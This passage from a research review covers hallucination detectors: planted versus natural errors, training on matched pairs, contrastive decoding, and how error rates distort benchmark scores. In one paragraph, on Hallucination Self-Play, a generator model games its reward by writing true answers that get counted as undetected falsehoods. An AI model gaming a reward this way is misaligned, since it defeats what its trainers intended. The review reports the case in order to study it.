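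With this extra data, the detector's F1 rose from 77.5 to 78.1 on summaries that a model had deliberately edited, a gain within the margin of error. On summaries with errors that people had marked in models' ordinary output, F1 rose from 44.7 to 47.6, a modest gain but larger than the margin of error. The detector still missed errors in wording close to the source. Harary and colleagues examined 30 cases in which it had wrongly accepted a text and attributed 10 of them to this similar wording.

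A fixed set of false examples can also stop being useful once the detector has learned their patterns. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a generator of false answers alongside the detector in *Hallucination Self-Play*. The generator writes a false answer about a document, and the detector judges it ten times. The generator's reward is the share of attempts in which the detector misses the error, so an answer caught three times earns 0.7. However, an answer that the detector never catches earns nothing, because it may be too hard to learn from.

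The generator learned to get high rewards by writing true answers, because the detector correctly found no error in them and they were counted as undetected falsehoods. Yang and colleagues then gave a reward only if the text omitted the known correct answer or contained a name that appears in neither the question nor the document. Of the ten answers they examined from each version, none was false without these checks, and nine were false with the full set of safeguards.

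A drawback of these safeguards is that the generator gets no reward for some of the subtle factual errors that specialists worry about most. For example, an answer that keeps the correct name but drops a qualifier passes neither check.

The first detector scored 82.5 on a cleaned version of the 11 datasets that Lin and colleagues used (F1 averaged over supported and unsupported claims). One round of training with a fixed generator raised the score to 83.3, but a second round lowered it to 73.6. With a generator that kept adapting, the score rose to 83.8 and then 84.4. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, scored 86.1 on the same test, so the 4-billion-parameter detector came close when it had the source. For now, the clearest benefit of such training may be a lower cost of checking, since larger models can already do this task at least as well.

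### A habit of scrutiny or a list of facts

A matched pair could teach a detector the fact it contains, such as which enzyme aspirin blocks. It could also teach the detector to check each name, number and qualifier in an answer instead of judging the overall impression. This general skill would be more useful, because no set of pairs can cover more than a tiny share of specialist knowledge.

Pandit and colleagues got mixed results when they trained the 3B version of HaluCheck on one dataset at a time. Training on HaluEval alone raised its accuracy on MedHallu from 56.6% to 64.4%, but training on MedHallu alone lowered its accuracy on HaluEval from 73.2% to 59.3%. A general ability to detect false answers should have improved accuracy in both cases. The drop suggests that the model learned what false answers look like in MedHallu, and the researchers attribute it to overfitting to that dataset's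 style and content.

The rise might also have come from practice that any labelling task could provide, because the 3B model was not far above chance on MedHallu before training and may still have needed to learn the task.

Training pairs don't have to come from the same writer as the test errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on false statements that Qwen3-32B inserted into scientific peer reviews, and tested them on statements inserted by Mistral and Llama models. On the first of its three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors had therefore learned more than Qwen3-32B's way of writing errors, although the kinds of error were the same throughout.

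The best evidence that training can instil a habit comes from a different method. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to check their own short answers. The model answers a trivia question, writes and answers a related question, and then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original question disagree, it declines to answer. Some training examples contain false answers, which the researchers left out of the loss so that the model would learn how to respond to mistakes without being trained to repeat them.

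For Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the share of questions answered wrongly from 22.0% to 9.7%, while the share answered correctly fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. The effect also held on datasets not used in training. But the learned behavior relies on disagreement between answers, so like other consistency checks, it can miss errors that the model repeats across answers.

A habit is probably enough when the checker has a source to compare against. If the source states that aspirin blocks cyclooxygenase, a habit of comparing names will expose "phospholipase A2". Without the source, the checker needs to know the right enzyme as well as have the habit. Lin, Harary and Yang and their colleagues all gave their detectors the source, so their results provide little evidence about checking from memory.

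A better test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train a detector on pairs from one subject, such as pharmacology, and test it on another, such as geology, with and without sources. If the detector improved only with sources, it would have learned to compare texts. If it improved without them, that would suggest training had helped it use knowledge it already had.

### Using false answers to steer generation

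Some researchers use deliberate errors to reduce a model's own errors rather than to train a checker. In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to get facts wrong. At each step, both models score every possible next word, and the system subtracts a multiple (*β*) of the second model's score from the ordinary model's. It chooses only among words that the ordinary model already rates highly.

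Suppose the ordinary model is writing about cell division and scores "RNA" at 5.2 and "DNA" at 5.0, so it would choose the wrong word. The bad model scores them at 4.0 and 2.0. With *β* at 1, subtracting the bad model's scores leaves 1.2 for "RNA" and 3.0 for "DNA", so the system writes "DNA".

To make the bad model, Guo and colleagues took correct sentences and marked the words that state the answer. They trained normally on the other words and multiplied the loss on the marked ones by a small number, *α*. The formula they give only weakens the model's training towards the correct fact, although they describe it as pushing the model away from that fact. As written, it would produce a model that learns to write fluent sentences but learns little about the facts in them.

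The method worked well on old models. It raised Llama 2 7B's average across three scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, from 40.1 to 53.2. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 42.2 without the method. In biographies, the share of statements supported by a reference source rose from 63.8% to 68.1%. Some of the TruthfulQA gain may come from the difference in style between the test's true and false answers.

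Matched pairs can serve the same purpose through DPO. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) pairs correct code with versions that contain a wrong method, parameter, variable or import, and trains a code model to prefer the correct version. A model trained this way may need less checking, but the training doesn't give readers a way to check answers from other sources.

### Locating errors and grounding names

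Wang and colleagues also proposed a second remedy, training models to locate errors. Matched pairs suit this well because simply comparing the two answers shows which words changed. Harary and colleagues located the errors in one of their test sets this way, by removing the words that an original summary and its altered version shared at the beginning and end and treating what remained as the error.

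The training labels also teach the detector where an error occurs. If a summary contains one marked error, every fragment that stops before it is labelled supported, and every fragment that includes it is labelled unsupported. "A 120-member parliament" and "a 170-member parliament" differ only in the number, so the detector learns that the error is there. Rechecking the summary as it grows can then show roughly where the detector's verdict changes.

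The main difficulty is that wrong words are rare. If 2 words in a 100-word answer are wrong, a detector that marks nothing still classifies 98% of the words correctly. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by giving likely errors more weight in the loss. In the 100-word answer, a weight of 49 on each wrong word would make the 2 wrong words count as much in total as the 98 correct ones. A high weight may also lead the detector to mark correct words as errors.

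In *HAD*, Xu and colleagues trained models to detect, classify, locate and correct errors, but their method allows for only one wrong passage per text. They suggest splitting longer answers into smaller units first. HaluCheck gives only one label for the whole answer, so it doesn't locate errors.

Entity grounding, the third proposal, links each name in an answer to an entry in a database or record and checks the answer's claims about it. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a checker for medical answers, gives an example. A laboratory report listed lactate dehydrogenase at 204.50 units per litre and creatine kinase at 39.00, but the answer gave 204.50 as the creatine kinase value. A checker that looked for the name and the number separately would have found both in the report. To catch the error, the checker had to match each value to its test.

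The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGuard averaged 73.9% accuracy on MedHallu and another medical test when it could retrieve documents. Its training combined six specialised skills, including matching names with values, locating risky passages and checking calculations, so we can't tell from this average how much the matching contributed.

*CuraView* (2026) uses a graph of linked medical facts in a similar way to check hospital discharge summaries. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences in summaries by Meditron-7B, a medical language model. Doctors did not review the flags, so the result doesn't show how many were correct.

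Unlike contrastive training or localisation, grounding can supply a fact that the checker never learned. With a database of drug targets, even a model that knew no pharmacology could check which enzyme aspirin targets. The database would help less with an answer that names the right drug and disease but omits that the trial lasted only 26 weeks, because every name would match the database.

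## Do detectors that find planted errors also find natural ones?

Researchers trained or tested most of the detectors described so far on planted errors. Readers need a detector that finds natural errors, and a good score on planted errors is only partial evidence that it will. The few direct comparisons give mixed results, partly because tests with planted errors and tests with natural errors usually differ in other ways too.

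### Why researchers plant errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) lists four difficulties with natural errors: they are infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary from model to model, and are expensive to label. Planting errors avoids all four. Labeling, for example, takes almost no work because whoever plants an error knows where it is. Researchers can also plant new errors whenever the old ones leak into a model's training data.

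Planting errors saves much of the work of finding natural ones. *HalluPeer*, which presents a collection of scientific peer reviews with planted errors, also tests its detectors on natural errors. To find these, two experts read 1,161 real reviews alongside the papers under review and found 20 errors.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) also describes semi-natural errors, which fall between planted and natural ones. The model makes these errors itself, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding a text that the model needs. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) instead built its dataset, TRIVIA+, from questions on which a commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, since such answers are more often wrong. About 35% of the resulting examples contain an error. These are real errors,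 but the filter raised their rate and probably removed some subtle factual errors, because an answer with one wrong word can still share most of its words with the correct one.

### How planted errors can differ

A model told to write something false may leave traces of that instruction, such as an odd tone or an overly specific invented detail. Replacing words in existing text can also produce unnatural errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted errors in Japanese newspaper articles by replacing words automatically. When they inspected the results, they found 75 cases that a reader could detect from bad grammar or the new word alone, and 30 that contained no error.

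Labels for planted errors are less reliable than they seem. Some answers labeled false may be true, as in *MedHallu*, and Chen and colleagues point out that answers labeled correct may contain unnoticed natural errors.

The mix of error types can differ too. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted the errors in 234 corrections printed by the newspaper Nikkei and compared them with 620 false answers by language models. The journalists had often written the wrong unit, the wrong power of ten, or a wrong character with the right pronunciation. Only one of the 620 model errors fell into any of these categories. The models tended to give a wrong number with the right number of digits, or to name one former prime minister instead of another. GPT-5.4 detected wrong units and powers of ten relatively easily, so a test with many such errors would overstate how well it checks AI answers.

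### Length as a giveaway

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that judging answers by length alone often worked as well as or better than using more sophisticated detectors. False answers were longer and varied more in length. This was also true in HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers.

Answer length can also predict natural errors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI answers about chest X-rays, length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78, and 97% of the longest fifth of answers contained an error. In a simple statistical model, adding three other features, including the AI model's confidence, raised the AUROC only from 0.843 to 0.858.

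Length predicts errors here because longer answers make more claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 2 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 claims has a 64% chance. But length doesn't help anyone find the false claim. It also didn't predict errors on narrow questions with short answers, where the AUROC was 0.45.

### False answers written from memory

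Marín tried to collect false answers without asking for them, by having a non-expert write 212 answers from memory. Each question had a single accepted answer, which Marín verified against authoritative sources, and the two answers in each pair differed in length by no more than 20%. The questions covered nine subjects, the largest being programming (65), finance (40) and medicine (40). For comparison, Marín also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write plausible false answers to the same questions, and took 500 pairs from HaluEval. The detector was the simple one described earlier, which picks the answer whose embedding is closer to the question. The ranges cover four encoders.

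| False answers | Correct answer picked | Similarity between true and false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude, on request | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
| HaluEval (ChatGPT, on request) | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

Marín argues that a detector scoring 95% on HaluEval is mostly picking up traces of the instruction to write something false. This doesn't fit well with the results for Claude, which had the same kind of instruction but wrote false answers about as hard to detect as the non-expert's. HaluEval is probably easy for other reasons, such as its questions or the form of its answers. With some encoders, its true and false answers had a similarity of only about 0.1, so they must have differed in far more than one fact. Carefully written false answers may therefore be as hard to detect as unprompted ones, at least for this detector.

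Accuracy also depended on the subject. The detector picked the correct answer 88% of the time on questions about how something in the world works, but only 57% of the time in subjects where answers follow a fixed pattern. One false answer described GROUP BY, a database command that combines rows with the same value, as a way to split a query across several machines. It had the same form as a correct explanation.

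These results have narrow support. One English speaker wrote all the false answers from memory, and Marín alone designed and analysed the test. A person with gaps in memory may also make different errors from those a model makes. Most of these answers seem to be wrong throughout, whereas a subtle factual error appears in an otherwise sound answer.

### Adding errors step by step

Another way to test a checker is to add errors to a correct answer in stages and see whether the score it gives falls each time. *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can We Trust the Judges?"; Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A language model paraphrased each correct answer to make level 0. Software then picked out the facts in it, excluded any that overlapped with the question, and divided the most important ones into four groups. At each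 later level, the model changed the facts in one more group, so level 4 contained all the errors.

Kendall's tau is −1 if a detector's score always falls as errors are added, and about 0 if the score is unrelated to the number of errors. Six model judges had taus between −0.70 and −0.86. Checkers that split the answer into claims and compared them with the correct answer had taus between −0.94 and −0.96, but outside a test nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

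Tau can also hide failures on subtle errors. Five levels make ten pairs. A judge that always preferred level 1 to level 0, the comparison closest to a subtle factual error, would still score −0.8 if it ordered the other nine pairs correctly.

One example shows how hard it is to control planted errors. In an answer about whom the United States won its independence from, the level 1 change moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. But the answer still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places an earlier vote "two days earlier, on July 2", so a reader who knew no history could spot the contradiction. The answer to the question itself stays correct until level 4, which replaces British rule with Spanish rule. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In a blind comparison on 20 questions, two evaluators mostly had no overall preference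 between the automatic changes and a human expert's, so people may also find planted errors hard to control.

### When errors are rare

Most tests with planted errors contain about as many wrong answers as correct ones. Suppose a judge has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.66 on such a test, close to GPT-4o's result on *ReFACT*, and someone then uses it on 1,000 answers, 50 of which contain an error. That error rate is realistic for everyday questions, since OpenAI's grader found a major error in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses.

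With a recall of 0.66, the judge catches 33 of the 50 errors. Its false alarm rate *F*, the share of correct answers that it flags, follows from its precision *P* and recall *R* on the balanced set:

*F* = *R*(1 − *P*)/*P* = 0.66 × 0.33/0.67 = 0.325

Out of 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, the detector flags 33 of the wrong answers and about 309 of the correct ones, so fewer than one in ten flags are right. The 658 answers that pass still include 17 wrong ones, so a pass lowers the risk of an error only from 5% to 2.6%.

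For half of its flags to be right, the judge could wrongly flag at most 3.5% of the correct answers (33), instead of 32.5%. When errors are rare, the person reading the flags usually benefits more from fewer false alarms than from a few more caught errors.

### The same detector on both kinds of error

The rarity of natural errors also distorts comparisons with planted ones. Harary and colleagues tested three summary checkers on both kinds. F1 was between 0.70 and 0.78 on planted errors and between 0.28 and 0.48 on natural ones. These scores are not directly comparable, because half of the text fragments in the planted set contained an error, compared with 7.8% in the natural set.

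The middle column below shows each detector's estimated F1 at the lower rate if it caught errors and raised false alarms as often as it did on the planted set. The estimate assumes that precision and recall were equal on that set.

| Detector | Planted errors | Estimate for 7.8% errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniTrue (the model they started from) | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| MiniCheck (an existing detector) | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
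| MiniTruePrefixes (their final version) | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

All three did at least as well on natural errors as this estimate predicts, so rarity alone could explain the drop. The natural errors may also have been easier to see because they were longer, averaging 12 tokens compared with 4 for the planted ones.

Chen and colleagues found that a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66 to 69% on TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth, the collection of natural errors that Harary and colleagues also used. The rarity of errors can't explain this gap, because errors make up 29% of RAGTruth and 35% of TRIVIA+, and a detector that kept its HaluEval accuracy would still score about 99% at those rates. Part of the gap may come from the length of the source texts, which average 344 characters in HaluEval and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Even so, a test on which a detector scores 99.6% is too easy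 to show much about how it would perform on harder material.

GPT-5.4 also did much worse on natural errors in the newspaper study by Iwamoto and colleagues. When it had to mark the wrong words without consulting sources, its F1 was 52.0% on planted errors and 16.9% on 147 errors that Nikkei had corrected in print. Nearly every text in both sets contained an error, so a difference in error rates probably doesn't explain the gap. But the natural errors were a hard sample, because the newspaper's editors had already missed them. The planted errors could also appear several times in an article, because the software replaced every occurrence of the chosen word. Journalists had made the natural errors, so the result may not hold for errors made by models.

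In the most informative comparison, *HalluPeer* trained detectors only on planted errors and then ran them on the 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained an error.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | Correct reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% |
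| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

Training on planted errors helped both Qwen models find more natural errors and raise fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that some of the skill carries over. The result of 20 out of 20 leaves the true detection rate uncertain, since a detector that catches 86% of errors would find all 20 about one time in twenty.

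The trained Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms on real reviews, wrongly flagging 22% of them, compared with about 10% of correct reviews in a test with planted errors. One likely reason is that the researchers planted errors only in reviews whose main points agreed with the final assessment of the paper, so the detector had seen few messier reviews. Some false alarms occurred where reviewers repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages, experts confirmed only 11 errors, such as a reviewer writing that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2.

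Without special training, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three errors but raised only three false alarms. It was by far the most useful of these detectors for someone who has to read the flags. Here too, reviewers, not a model, made the natural errors, and each detector could compare the review with the paper.

### What a sound test needs

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a sound test, though only for models that turn business problems described in words into equations and code. A typical error turns "exactly two" into "at most two". Checking only the final number isn't enough to catch such errors, because for some models up to 31% of the solutions with the right number contained one. The test has three parts: 484 correct solutions to measure false alarms, 1,266 solutions with planted errors to measure how well detectors locate errors, and 6,292 model-written solutions that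 specialists labelled in full.

A similar test for specialist answers would have six requirements, each of which guards against a different failure:

- **Natural errors labelled by specialists.** Without them, a detector can succeed by learning how researchers write false statements. Labels by non-specialists would also count an error they overlooked as a correct statement, and penalise a detector for finding it. Specialists' time is expensive, so planted errors remain useful for measuring localisation.
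- **Realistic error rates.** These guard against a detector that looks accurate on a balanced set but buries its users in false alarms. Researchers can still include extra errors to save money, as long as they convert the results to the real rate.
- **Unseen domains.** A detector may have learned the habits of one subject or dataset, as HaluCheck probably did when it scored only about 59% on average on datasets outside its training. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another.
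- **Localisation as well as detection.** This exposes a detector that rejects an answer for the wrong reason. Scoring it takes care, because people mark errors differently. When Belikova and Rykov compared one annotator's marks with the majority of the others, the average overlap was only 0.56, barely above the 0.5 that *ReFACT* requires of a model. They propose a more lenient measure, but marking a single character inside each error earns a perfect score on it, so they advise reporting the overlap too.
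- **Newer models' answers.** Otherwise a detector may get credit for catching mistakes that models no longer make. TRIVIA+ appeared in 2026, but its answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral and a commercial model released in 2024. If larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples, as Tan and colleagues found, answers from old models will also flatter consistency checks.
- **A baseline that sees only surface features.** A simple classifier could use length, formatting and common words, without access to sources or to what the answer means. If it scores nearly as well as the detector, the detector's score is poor evidence that it can check facts. Natural errors need this baseline as much as planted ones do, as the chest X-ray answers show.
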